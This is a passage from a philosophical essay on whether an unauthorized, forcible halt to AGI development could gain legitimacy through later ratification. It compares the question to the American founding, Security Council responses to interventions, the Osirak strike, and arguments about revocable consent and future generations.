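The gallery owner can refuse the painting because he doesn't depend on his assistant, she answers to him, and the seller can take the painting back. Congress had some of the same advantages over Captain Little. It existed before he seized the ship and did not owe its power to him, Little was personally liable, and money could repair most of the damage.

No independent body could ratify a decisive halt on behalf of humanity. The UN General Assembly is independent of most possible actors, but its members are governments, and it has no general power to legislate for individuals. A national legislature could judge its own government, as Congress judged Lincoln, but only on behalf of its own citizens. If the actor controlled the legislature's security or its information about AGI, the legislature's judgment might not be independent either.

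How exposed the actor would be depends on who it is. A company director who sabotaged data centres and then surrendered to the police would be almost as exposed as Little. The government of a superpower would be exposed only if its own courts and voters could remove it. An actor serious about ratification could make itself more exposed, for example by publishing its evidence and giving up the means it had used.

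The condition a halt has most difficulty meeting is that the act can be undone or compensated for. Somebody could pay the owners of the data centres and find work for the engineers, but no payment could restore the years the sick man might have gained from AGI.

Gross's model does not require an act to be reversible, since the public can refuse to ratify what it cannot undo. People who could never restart AGI might still put the actor on trial and convict it, so an acquittal would be meaningful. But they would be deciding only whether to punish the actor. Whatever the verdict, the engineer who wanted her laboratory back would not get it.

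## Founding moments and revolutions

A principal can ratify an agent's act only if the principal existed when the agent acted. The founders of a state often have no such principal. They claim to act for the people, but the people may be unable to speak as one body until the founders have given them a constitution. A defender of a decisive halt might cite in its favor the many respected governments that began with acts nobody had authorized.

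### The founding paradox

If a constitution gets its authority only from the people, they must decide together to grant it, which requires rules about who may vote and how large a majority is enough. A constitution normally supplies those rules. If the people adopted them in an earlier vote, that vote needed rules too. According to *Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida* (Kitus, 2021), the French revolutionary Emmanuel Sieyès called this a "vicious circle". Sieyès placed the nation's will above every constitution, but that does not explain how to find out what the nation wills before it has any way of voting.

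Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people need public spirit to choose good laws, but that good laws are what produce public spirit, so "the effect would have to become the cause". His solution was a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who drafts the laws and persuades people to accept them, usually by attributing them to the gods.

Rousseau's lawgiver has no power to legislate or to rule. He can only propose laws, which the people must then adopt by a free vote. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up his throne before giving the city its laws. An actor that imposes a halt and then enforces it holds both powers, so it is not a lawgiver in Rousseau's sense, though it might like to see itself as one.

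In *Declarations of Independence*, a 1976 lecture in Virginia, Jacques Derrida finds a similar circle in the American declaration of 1776. The delegates in Congress signed it "by the authority of the good people" of the colonies, but no independent American people yet existed to give them that authority. As Derrida puts it, "The signature invents the signer." If independence succeeds, the delegates turn out to have represented a people all along. He thinks it is impossible to decide whether the Declaration reports that Americans are free or makes them free, and that the Declaration depends on this ambiguity to work.

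This explains well how founders claim authority, but it applies to bad foundings as well as good ones. The Confederate constitution of 1861 also began with "We, the people", and its framers wanted to protect slavery.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Revolution* that those who meet to constitute a new government "are themselves unconstitutional". The Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (2013) explains that she found an answer to this problem in mutual promises. The Declaration says "We hold these truths to be self-evident", and Arendt thought its authority came from the words "we hold", by which the signers committed themselves to one another, rather than from God or self-evidence. She also stressed that the colonists had experience of making and keeping such promises because they had long governed themselves through townships and assemblies.

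Honig (1991), in an article also called *Declarations of Independence*, thinks Arendt dismissed the appeals to God and self-evident truth too easily. A promise works only among people who already share the practice of promising, and they did not create that practice by promising. Honig nevertheless finds an idea of "resistibility" in Arendt. People can contest an authority that rests on their own promises, but not a command from God. What people can do after the founding therefore matters. Founders may be unable to get permission before they start, but they can leave people free to refuse or change what they propose.

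### The Convention of 1787

The American Constitution is probably the best example for a defender of unauthorized founding. In February 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose of revising" the Articles of Confederation, under which the thirteen states had united. Amending the Articles required the approval of Congress and every state legislature. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it, but only among the states that had done so. Specially elected conventions, rather than the state legislatures, would vote on ratification.

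In *The Founding Revisited* (2011), Klarman calls the Constitutional Convention illegal, partly because the Articles of Confederation required amendments to come from Congress. The Independence Institute rejects this view and attributes the original complaints partly to legal ignorance. But even James Madison, one of the Constitution's main architects, admitted that the delegates had departed from their instructions on one point.

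In *The Federalist 40* (1788), Madison argued that Congress had asked the delegates both to revise the Articles of Confederation and to create a government adequate to the country's needs, and that if the two conflicted, they should give up the first to achieve the second. He admitted that they had departed from their instructions in one respect, by letting the Constitution take effect once nine states ratified it instead of all thirteen. He said it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve, and reminded readers that a majority in a state with a sixtieth of the population had recently done so. He was referring to Rhode Island, which had blocked a federal import tax.

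Madison also argued that the Convention had only given advice, and that its draft was worth no more than the paper it was written on unless the people approved it. Their disapproval would "destroy it for ever", and their approval would "blot out all antecedent errors and irregularities". He added that a whole people cannot spontaneously act together, so somebody has to make an unauthorized proposal.

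This answers the founding paradox well for proposals. Anyone may draft a contract for two other people, and the draft wrongs neither of them while it is unsigned. The delegates may have broken faith with the legislatures that sent them, but they had not yet changed any citizen's rights. Madison ended with a different argument, that people should accept good advice even from someone with no authority to give it. That is a reason to adopt the Constitution on its merits, whether or not the people had consented to it.

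Some circularity remains, because the Convention itself wrote the rule that nine states were enough to ratify the Constitution. *Illegal Constitution* (1987) traces the Constitution's legal force to a "preconstitutional rule", much as Kelsen traced a constitution's validity to a basic norm. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal argued in 1995 that the Federalists, who supported the Constitution, made up for breaking the rules by winning over one existing institution after another. Congress could have refused to send the draft to the states, and a state legislature could have refused to call a convention, as Rhode Island's repeatedly did.

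### Who voted

*The Cunning of Reason* (Fried, 2018), a review of Klarman's *The Framers' Coup* (2016), reports that about 2,000 delegates sat in the state conventions. The electorate that chose them was often broader than usual. In New York, all free men over 21 could vote for delegates, although only those with property could vote for the state legislature.

Law or custom excluded enslaved people and nearly all women from ratifying the Constitution. Enslaved people made up almost 700,000 of the 3.9 million people counted in the 1790 census. The Constitution required states to return anyone who escaped from slavery, and it bound Native Americans' neighbours to a government that would soon compete for Native land. If Madison was right that the people's approval blotted out earlier irregularities, it did so only for those who had a say.

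The contest was uneven even among voters. Klarman reports that South Carolina's coastal districts, with fewer than 29,000 people in total, had 143 delegates, while the backcountry, with nearly four times as many people, had 93. A coastal resident therefore had about six times as much representation. Only twelve of the country's more than ninety newspapers and magazines published much criticism of the Constitution. In Pennsylvania, the Constitution's supporters dragged opposing legislators into the chamber to form a quorum so that the legislature could call a convention quickly.

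The results were close in three of the most important states. Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168, Virginia by 89 to 79, and New York by 30 to 27. If ten delegates in Massachusetts, six in Virginia and two in New York had switched sides, all three would have voted no. Klarman doubts that the Union could have succeeded without them, and thinks a national referendum might have gone either way.

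Opponents of the Constitution did gain some concessions. To win ratification in Massachusetts, the Federalists agreed to recommend amendments once the new government was running, and they made similar deals elsewhere. Madison, who had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, promised one while campaigning for a seat in the first Congress and then pushed it through. But he rejected nearly all the amendments that would have weakened the federal government, such as limits on its power to tax. The Federalists also refused to hold a second convention, where opponents could have reopened the whole plan.

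Klarman (2019), in *The Constitution As a Coup Against Public Opinion*, calls ratification "reasonably democratic", although he thinks the Constitution was partly designed to reduce popular influence on the government. Both judgements seem fair, because a voter could influence whether the country adopted the Constitution but had much less influence over what was in it.

### The states that said no

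North Carolina's convention declined to ratify the Constitution in 1788. Rhode Island held a popular vote instead of a convention. The Federalists boycotted the vote, and the Constitution was rejected by more than ten to one. Small State Big History reports that armed opponents came to an ox roast in Providence on the Fourth of July and left the Federalists in peace only after they agreed not to mention the Constitution.

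The nine-state rule took away the power either state had under the Articles to stop the change for everyone, and left each able to keep only itself out. Staying out also became harder once the others had joined. Klarman's list of the disadvantages includes losing federal military protection, facing trade sanctions, and having no say in where to put the capital. New York's delegates had faced the same pressure. Ten states had ratified by the time they voted, so the new country would exist whatever they decided, and their vote settled only whether New York would join it.

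North Carolina ratified in November 1789. Congress threatened Rhode Island with trade sanctions the following spring, and its convention finally ratified by 34 votes to 32. It is hard to say how far this was coercion, since the other states did not owe Rhode Island free trade and had good reason to want a common market. But a delegate who voted yes to keep the port of Providence open consented to join under pressure that the nine-state rule had helped to create. His vote did not show that he approved of the Constitution, still less of the way the Philadelphia Convention had set aside his state's veto.

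### The Loyalists

Some opponents of the American Revolution could not vote on its results because they had left. The historian Maya Jasanoff estimates in *Liberty's Exiles* (2011) that about 60,000 Loyalists, colonists who had sided with Britain, went into exile and took some 15,000 enslaved people with them. Together they were about one in forty of the population. Roughly half of the Loyalists went to Nova Scotia and other parts of what is now Canada, and others went to Britain or the Caribbean. The exiles included several thousand Black people whom the British had promised freedom, and for whom an American victory could have meant a return to slavery.

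The departure of Loyalists made Americans look slightly more united without changing anybody's mind. If the population had been evenly divided over independence and everyone who left had opposed it, support among those who remained would have risen from 50% to just over 51%. Most Loyalists stayed, and they probably accounted for more of the apparent agreement. Some had changed their minds, while others kept quiet in states that had confiscated Loyalists' property or barred people from voting unless they swore allegiance.

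Many Loyalist exiles liked strong central government, so some might have voted for the Constitution in 1788. Their absence matters more to the claim that Americans as a whole came to endorse independence, because the meaning of that claim depends on whether "Americans" includes people like a merchant who lost his house in Boston and died in Halifax.

In the peace treaty of 1783, Congress promised only to recommend that the states return the exiled Loyalists' confiscated property, and most states did little. The British government eventually paid the Loyalists about £3 million in compensation. Opponents of a worldwide halt would have no outside government to compensate them or take them in.

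### Kant on revolution

Immanuel Kant thought that people never have a right to revolt, even against an unjust ruler. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argued that a constitution cannot contain such a right, because somebody would have to judge between the people and the supreme authority, and that judge would then be the supreme authority. If the people claimed the role, they would be judging their own case.

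Yet Kant also held that once a revolution has succeeded and established a new constitution, citizens must obey the new government, even though the revolution that founded it remains wrong. Without a public authority, he thought, people can settle their rights only by force, so they must accept whichever authority actually governs. The deposed king may even keep his right to the throne, because the uprising that removed him was unjust.

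Kant's view seems too harsh on revolutionaries. Under it, the victims of a murderous government may only complain and wait, and many people would agree with Locke that they may resist. But even if Kant was wrong about revolution, his distinction between obedience and permission still holds. He admired the French Revolution from a distance, and in 1798 he took spectators' sympathy for it as a sign of humanity's moral progress, without concluding that the French had been entitled to revolt. He endorsed their aims, as the owner of the felled oak might endorse the removal of his tree.

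Kant's argument gives the engineer who lost her laboratory a reason to obey the rules of a halt once governments have adopted them. But this reason applies only to a government that provides courts and laws, so a company that kept destroying data centres could not demand her obedience.

Kant had a further objection to rebels that applies directly to a secret halt. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret. Rebels would defeat their plan by announcing it, and so would an actor that relied on surprise. A defender might answer that the actor could announce a general policy, such as "we will disable any system that is about to kill everyone", and conceal only the date. That answer is reasonable for a superpower, which could still carry out the policy after announcing it. But Kant saw that passing the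 test proves little in such a case, because an actor with overwhelming power has no need to hide its plans.

### A proposal and an accomplished halt

Madison's defence of the Convention would cover anyone who, without authority, wrote and published a plan for a halt, as Scher and colleagues have done. Their draft agreement binds nobody unless governments adopt it, and governments can amend or reject it.

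A treaty could also follow the nine-state rule, taking effect among the countries that ratified it once enough had done so. But while Rhode Island outside the Union was mainly a nuisance to its neighbours, a country outside a halt might build the system the halt was meant to prevent. The coalition would therefore want to bind countries that refused. The Constitution never gave nine states power to govern the other four, although it gave them ways to make refusal expensive.

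A decisive halt would take effect before people were asked to approve it, whereas the Constitution was only a proposal until the states ratified it. Rejection by five states would have ended the Convention's draft, but if most of humanity rejected a halt the morning after, the data centres would still be out of action. Madison's argument that the people's approval would blot out what came before relied on their disapproval being able to "destroy it for ever", so it does not apply to a halt.

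The actor could still imitate the founders by asking elected conventions in each country whether the halt should continue, and by accepting amendments such as an exemption for medical systems. Opponents might then win real concessions, as they did in Massachusetts. But the conventions' approval would cover only the halt's continuation, just as a trial patient's deferred consent covers only continued participation in the trial.

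Even this much would be harder to arrange for the whole world. The thirteen states already had legislatures that could organise elections, and voters who broadly accepted the results, whereas many countries today hold no free elections. A defender could cite Derrida's argument that Americans were not an independent people until somebody signed for them, and add that a halt might likewise turn humanity into a political community. Perhaps it would, but several colonial assemblies had told their delegates to support independence before anyone signed the Declaration. A laboratory that acted alone in humanity's name would have no comparable instructions.

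## Unauthorized military interventions endorsed afterwards

Since 1945, the UN Security Council has been able to authorize in advance a war that the UN Charter would otherwise ban. Some governments have intervened without asking for authorization, and the Council has afterwards praised them or worked with the results. Defenders of such interventions describe the Council's response as retrospective approval.

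### Permission from the Security Council

The Council can authorize force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, notes that the idea of a threat has widened since 1945, and lists terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the new dangers. The Council could presumably treat an AGI project as a threat too. Regional organisations need the Council's authorization for what Article 53 of the Charter calls "enforcement action". The article doesn't explicitly require the authorization to come first, and some lawyers have stressed that omission.

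A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. China and the United States, the two countries that lead AI development, could therefore each stop the Council from authorizing force against their own laboratories. In its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the General Assembly claimed a right to recommend force when a veto blocks the Council, but not against a mere threat to the peace, and an unfinished AGI would probably be no more than a threat. Vinuesa doubts that the Assembly can authorize force at all.

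### "Commends" and "authorizes"

In August 1990 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent troops into Liberia, where Charles Taylor's rebels had overrun most of the country. President Samuel Doe had asked for help, but he controlled little more than part of the capital. The UN Security Council first commented in January 1991, when it commended West African leaders for promoting peace. In Resolution 788 of November 1992, it commended ECOWAS "for its efforts to restore peace, security and stability in Liberia". The resolution also imposed an arms embargo but exempted the ECOWAS troops. The exemption is stronger evidence of approval than the praise, because it let ECOWAS keep arming a force that the Council had never authorized.

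Liberians had no comparable chance to give their opinion until the 1997 election, when about three quarters of voters chose Taylor, whom ECOWAS had kept from power. Many may have voted for him because they feared he would go back to war if he lost, so the result does not clearly show what they thought of the intervention either.

In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in May 1997. That October the Council demanded that the junta give up power, and authorized ECOWAS to enforce an embargo on oil and arms. A Nigerian-led ECOWAS force went much further in February 1998 and drove the junta out of the capital. In a presidential statement on 26 February, the Council welcomed the end of the junta's rule and commended the part ECOWAS had played "towards the peaceful resolution of this crisis", although ECOWAS had assaulted the city. The members evidently liked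 the result, but they did not say that ECOWAS had been entitled to achieve it by force.

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its forces from attacking the Albanian population of Kosovo. Two days later Russia proposed a Security Council resolution calling the bombing a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against. In June, after Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which authorized states and international organisations to establish a security presence in Kosovo. The resolution covered the troops who arrived from then on, but the Council neither approved nor condemned the eleven weeks of bombing that had made their arrival possible.

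Iraq is the weakest case of endorsement. The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded in March 2003, arguing that older resolutions authorized the invasion. In Resolution 1483, the Security Council recognized the United States and Britain as "occupying powers", called on them to administer the country effectively, and lifted most sanctions. France, Germany and Russia had opposed the invasion but voted for the resolution. Their votes were consistent with their opposition because the law of occupation applies to any army that controls foreign territory, whether or not it had a right to invade.

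| Intervention | Council's response | Delay | Main verb | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, August 1990 | Resolution 788 | 27 months | "Commends" | ECOWAS's efforts to restore peace |
| Sierra Leone, February 1998 | Presidential statement | 3 weeks | "Commends" | ECOWAS's role in resolving the crisis |
| Kosovo, March 1999 | Resolution 1244 | 11 weeks | "Authorizes" | A security force after the bombing |
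| Iraq, March 2003 | Resolution 1483 | 2 months | "Recognizing" | The occupiers' existing powers and duties |

In these cases the Council used its strongest verb, "authorizes", only for future actions. It used "commends" for past actions or said nothing about them. It could easily do the same after a decisive halt, by authorizing inspectors to keep the disabled data centres closed without approving the sabotage that had disabled them.

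### What later approval is worth

Some international lawyers give the Council's later approval more weight than its wording suggests. In *Recourse to Force* (2002), Thomas Franck compared UN bodies to a jury that upholds the law but excuses or mitigates a breach in extreme circumstances. He thought the Council had in effect approved ECOWAS's interventions retroactively. Alain Pellet gave Resolution 1244 similar importance.

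Monica Hakimi argued in 2018 that the UN Security Council can make an intervention lawful by condoning it, without changing the general rules. Johnstone, in *Condoning the Use of Force* (2018), agrees that the Council's approval matters legally, but doubts that its effect can be limited to one case. He argues that members have to apply a general rule to the facts when they condone an intervention, and that in doing so they interpret the rule.

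Johnstone's examples are Mali and Yemen, where the Council treated a man who had lost control of much of his country as its rightful leader. This supported the disputed view that a leader's legitimacy, rather than his control of territory, entitles him to invite foreign troops. In 2015, the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" against the Islamic State group. Johnstone thinks this condoned both the American claim to be acting in self-defence in Syria, because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to deal with the threat, and the Russian claim to be there at that government's invitation. He admits Liberia fits his account less well, because the Council never mentioned Doe's request for help.

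This disagreement would matter a great deal after a halt. If Hakimi is right, the Council could excuse one halt without changing the ban on force. If Johnstone is right, the Council's approval would support a general claim that states may attack a technology they consider dangerous enough, and another government might use that claim to justify attacking a rival's virus laboratory. Johnstone's view seems more realistic, because governments cite useful precedents regardless of what their drafters intended.

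Other lawyers, among them Olivier Corten, argue that the Council's later actions only manage the consequences of an intervention and do not authorize it. Once an army is in a country, somebody has to organize policing and food, and the inhabitants would suffer most if the Council refused to cooperate. Kosovo supports this view. Russia tried to have the bombing condemned, and it still opposed the bombing when it voted for Resolution 1244 less than three months later. In 2000 the Group of 77, which then included more than 130 developing countries, rejected any "right" of humanitarian intervention. Liberia is harder for the sceptics to explain, because the Council could have dealt with the consequences there without praising ECOWAS.

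*How Africa Shapes International Law* (Birath, 2024) reports that an independent commission on Kosovo called NATO's bombing "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission thought it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The commission therefore judged the bombing justified even though it was not permitted, as one can judge the neighbour's felling of the diseased oak.

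The African Union's Ezulwini Consensus of 2005 accepted that regional organisations need the UN Security Council's approval to intervene, but added that in urgent situations the Council could grant it "after the fact". The Council could still refuse, but a refusal could only end an operation that had already begun. The position concerns organisations whose members have agreed by treaty to some interventions in each other's affairs, whereas no country has agreed to let a foreign government or a company close its laboratories in an emergency.

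Birath argues that lawyers have neglected African practice. About twenty governments commented on NATO's bombing within the year, and scholars have written a great deal about it. ECOWAS has used or threatened force for three decades with little reaction. If states are legally equal, she argues, what West African states do should shape the law as much as what NATO does. She reads other states' silence as acquiescence, and suggests that the Council has praised ECOWAS so often that it may have lost the right to denounce similar operations.

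The complaint about unequal attention is fair, but it weakens the argument from silence. If foreign ministries and scholars paid little attention to West Africa, their silence is poor evidence that they accepted a new rule. Birath also searched only English-language material, although many ECOWAS countries work in French or Portuguese. Burkina Faso's president, for example, publicly opposed the Liberian intervention in 1990.

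### Votes that an intervener can block

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto any resolution against its own intervention, so the Council's failure to condemn the intervention doesn't show whether the other fourteen members approve of it. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9.

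The vote on Kosovo is better evidence, because Russia's draft would have failed even without a veto. Five of the twelve members who voted against it belonged to NATO, but the other members still opposed it by seven votes to three. Most of the uninvolved members evidently did not want to condemn the bombing while it was going on. They may still have thought it unlawful, and voted against the draft because an order to stop would have left Kosovo's Albanians defenceless against the Yugoslav army.

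This problem does not affect the praise for ECOWAS, since no ECOWAS country had a veto. But the permanent members had their own reason to praise ECOWAS, which was fighting wars they did not want to fight.

Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly can't override the veto, but every member can say what it thinks. After a halt, such a debate would be much better evidence of governments' opinions than whether a draft resolution passed. If the United States had disabled data centres in China, it could veto any condemnation and China could veto any approval. The Council would probably adopt nothing about the halt, and each side could cite the failure of the other's draft in its own favour.

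### The Osirak reactor

The closest precedent for stopping a dangerous technology by force is Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel's government said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to strike before it was running because a later attack would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A defender of a halt would similarly argue that the safest time to stop a lethal AI is before anyone has built it. However, the danger is also hardest to prove at that stage.

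Twelve days after the attack, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and says that Iraq is entitled to redress. Israel never paid any. The United States could have vetoed the resolution to protect its ally but voted for it, so the condemnation is far more informative than a vetoed one would have been. But the Council imposed no sanctions.

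Some governments later viewed the strike more favourably. In 1991, after American forces had fought Iraq over Kuwait, the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, gave the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with an inscription thanking him for making the American campaign "much easier". The praise was sincere, and it came from a country that had voted to condemn the attack. But Cheney had just been at war with Iraq and had benefited from the strike, and he could not waive Iraq's claim to redress. The Council has never withdrawn its condemnation.

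The strike also may not have deserved the praise. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, that foreign inspectors and technicians were watching it, and that Iraq's leaders had not yet fully committed to building a bomb. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 war, and it was much larger than foreign governments had realised.

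Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq would otherwise have had a reactor as well, and perhaps a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. This is possible, but Iraq would first have had to get past the inspectors or expel them, which would have alerted other governments. Anyone planning a halt would also have to take seriously the kind of risk Braut-Hegghammer describes, because an attack on the known AI laboratories might persuade governments to build AGI in secret, with larger budgets and less attention to safety.

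### The attack on Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. Both had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Contributors to Just Security, an online forum on security law, found the new Israeli operation harder to justify than the earlier one, partly because the June attacks had set the nuclear programme back and made the threat less imminent. An actor that halted AGI once might also find a second strike harder to justify, because the success of the first would have made the danger less urgent.

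Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American bases, and against Jordan. On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to 0, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemns these attacks "in the strongest terms" and demands that Iran stop them, but does not mention the American and Israeli campaign.

Russia then proposed a second resolution, which called for an end to the fighting and deliberately named no country. It received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions. This was five votes too few to pass, so it would have failed even without the American vote against it. But its failure doesn't mean the Council approved of the bombing, since the draft did not condemn the bombing. France abstained because the draft left out Iran's responsibility for the escalation.

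The UN's press release, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026)*, records that several members took care not to endorse the bombing. China pointed out that the Council had not authorized it. Liberia voted for the resolution, but its representative, speaking also for two other African members, warned that the Council must not endorse readings of the right of self-defence that went beyond the Charter's "core principles". The Council had earlier praised an intervention in Liberia that it had not authorized, in Resolution 788.

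Safia Southey, in Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026), argues that the resolution is legally incoherent. Iran claimed self-defence, and judging that claim requires asking whether Iran was attacked first. She adds that the United States was fighting the war while voting on it and presiding over the Council. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement, and the resolution's wording was close enough to enforcement for the United States to vote.

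Southey's objection to the American role is strong, but the resolution may be less incoherent than she thinks. A country under attack may strike back at its attacker, but that does not entitle it to bomb residential areas in a third country. Kuwait denied letting anyone launch attacks from its territory. The Council could therefore condemn much of what Iran did without deciding who had started the war. For the same reason, its resolution about Iran's attacks offers no support to the states that did start the war, whatever the motives of the roughly 135 governments that co-sponsored it. Southey suggests several motives, including economic dependence on the Gulf states and fear of Iranian missiles.

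The Council does not seem to have ruled on the bombing since. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) covers an emergency meeting held after new clashes in late June. It mentions Resolution 2817 and a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that China and Russia had vetoed. At the end of October Iran was still complaining about Western members' silence over the attacks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran censures UN Security Council double standard on nuclear inspections* (2026). As long as Iran keeps protesting, nobody can plausibly claim that it has acquiesced.

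A halt could lead to a similar vote. If the United States disabled China's data centres and China fired missiles at American bases in Japan, many governments would want the missiles to stop before they discussed the data centres. Unlike Iran, China could veto a resolution against itself, but a smaller country could not. If the Council condemned that country's retaliation, it would not have decided whether anyone had been entitled to disable its data centres.

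## Irreversibility and the judgment of later generations

A person who gives permission can usually take it back. A patient can cancel an operation beforehand or leave a drug trial halfway through. A decisive halt is hard to reverse, so people who welcomed it at first may have no way to end it if they change their minds. Their descendants will live with it too, and a defender of the halt may hope that these later generations will give the approval that people at the time did not.

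### Taking consent back

In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why a person's refusal today defeats their earlier consent. In one of his examples, Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the day of the appointment. Although the friend knows that this always happens and that Alfred will later say the piercing would have been fine, it would still be wrong to go ahead.

Dougherty thinks that saying the friend must respect Alfred's autonomy assumes what it is meant to explain, because Alfred made the earlier decision too, and a person who keeps an old promise is still governing himself. He instead compares living by a rule that lets a present refusal defeat past consent with living by one that treats consent like a promise nobody can take back.

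Dougherty prefers the first rule because people learn more over time, and their values tend to improve with experience. The rule also protects people from their own rash generosity, as when a man tells his boyfriend to come into his home whenever he likes, shortly before they become bitter enemies. And it leads to fewer mistakes, since it is easier to ask someone what she wants now than to work out exactly what she agreed to last month.

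He allows exceptions for binding contracts. A landlord may have to honour a fixed lease after changing his mind, because the tenant relies on it and the landlord has relatively little to lose. A permanent halt fits this exception poorly, even if everyone had voted for it, because the man with the degenerative illness could lose his life by being held to his vote.

A defender might prefer the example of Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be released. People who expect AGI to tempt them later might similarly vote for a halt they could not reverse. Dougherty discusses a version, devised by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the sirens' song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants. Dougherty thinks that sailors who kept him tied up would in effect be kidnapping him. When he polled a conference audience, 27 people disagreed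 with him and 10 agreed. But the majority's view does not apply to a halt that lasts for generations, because people born later never asked to be bound by it.

If nobody can reverse a halt, people lose the benefits of being able to change their minds. A woman who supported it may read new research and conclude that the danger was much smaller than she had thought. She can say so, but she is as unable to undo the halt as someone who opposed it from the beginning.

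### Halts that people can end

Acts can be irreversible in different ways. The neighbour who felled the oak cannot put it back, but he can pay for a new tree. Dougherty notes that bodily injuries are harder to compensate than property damage. Other arrangements, such as a one-year lease, end unless somebody renews them. Halts could differ in the same ways.

| Form of halt | How people could end it | Losses that money could not make good |
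|---|---|---|
| A treaty that lapses after five years | By not renewing it | The deaths of people whom AGI would have cured in that time |
| A permanent treaty with a procedure for repeal | By persuading enough governments | The same, for as long as the treaty lasts |
| Sabotage of the largest data centres | By rebuilding them, if the actor allows it | The same, and the deaths of any technicians |
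| An automatic system that disables every large computer and that nobody can switch off | They could not | Whatever AGI might have given to all later generations |

The first two leave people a choice that the last takes away, but their rules for ending the halt also matter. Suppose 40% of governments want to end it. The halt will end if it lapses unless two thirds vote to renew it, but it will go on if it continues until two thirds vote to repeal it, even though governments hold the same views in both cases.

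An actor that sabotaged data centres could spare the chip factories, the published research and the engineers, so that people could restart development later. This would make the halt less objectionable, but also less effective, since a company could wait and rebuild.

### When doing nothing is also irreversible

A strong reply in defense of a halt is that people can restart AGI development later if the halt left them the means to do so, but they cannot recover from extinction. If there is a serious risk of catastrophe, waiting keeps both options open.

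For the contented young teacher, building AGI now is worth 0.9 and a permanent halt is worth 1. Suppose a temporary halt would let researchers find out for certain whether AGI would be lethal, and people would then build it only if it was safe. Ignoring the cost of the delay, she would have a 60% chance of successful AGI, which she values at 1.5, and a 40% chance of a continued halt, so waiting is worth (0.6 × 1.5) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.3. The temporary halt is worth 0.3 more than a permanent one only because people can end it, so anyone who defends a halt as a way to keep options open has good reason to make it reversible.

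The sick man would still refuse the temporary halt because, although it preserves humanity's options, it probably doesn't preserve his. Building AGI now is worth 3 to him, while waiting is worth at most 2.2 if he has an even chance of outliving the halt.

The risk of an irreversible catastrophe could justify a halt, but it would not show that anyone had consented to the halt. Dougherty imagines that Bethany has refused to let a man cross her lawn. If a violent mob is chasing him, he may run across it anyway because his danger outweighs her refusal, but she still has not consented.

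### People who owe their existence to the halt

Later generations would know more about how the halt turned out, and few of them would have lost a career or an investment because of it. They might therefore seem to be better judges, but they would have a different stake in the answer, even if nobody had tried to shape their opinions.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that if your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, you would never have existed, because any child of theirs would have come from a different egg and sperm. Large policies affect whom people marry and when they have children, so Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. Hardly anyone alive today would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Small disturbances can also change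 who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions a 1974 British miners' strike that made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

Not every important policy has this effect so quickly. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman argues that mostly the same people might be born if nuclear weapons were banned, because warheads on submarines barely affect daily life unless someone fires them. A halt that closed only a few laboratories might also have little effect at first on who is born. But AGI would probably have changed how people worked, travelled and treated diseases, so worlds with and without it would eventually contain entirely different people.

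Suppose a pollster asks a woman born 150 years after a halt whether she is glad it happened. She would not exist without it, so she may well be glad whether it saved humanity or was a needless mistake. If 95% of her generation would approve in either case, then 95% approval does not help us tell which it was. Jefferson's ward was a fairer judge of his guardian's purchase, since he would have existed without it.

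Parfit describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone had told him that she had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have replied, "I waive this right". Chwang might count this as consent. But Parfit objects to the mother's decision because she could have waited and given a different child a better start, not because of what she did to this man.

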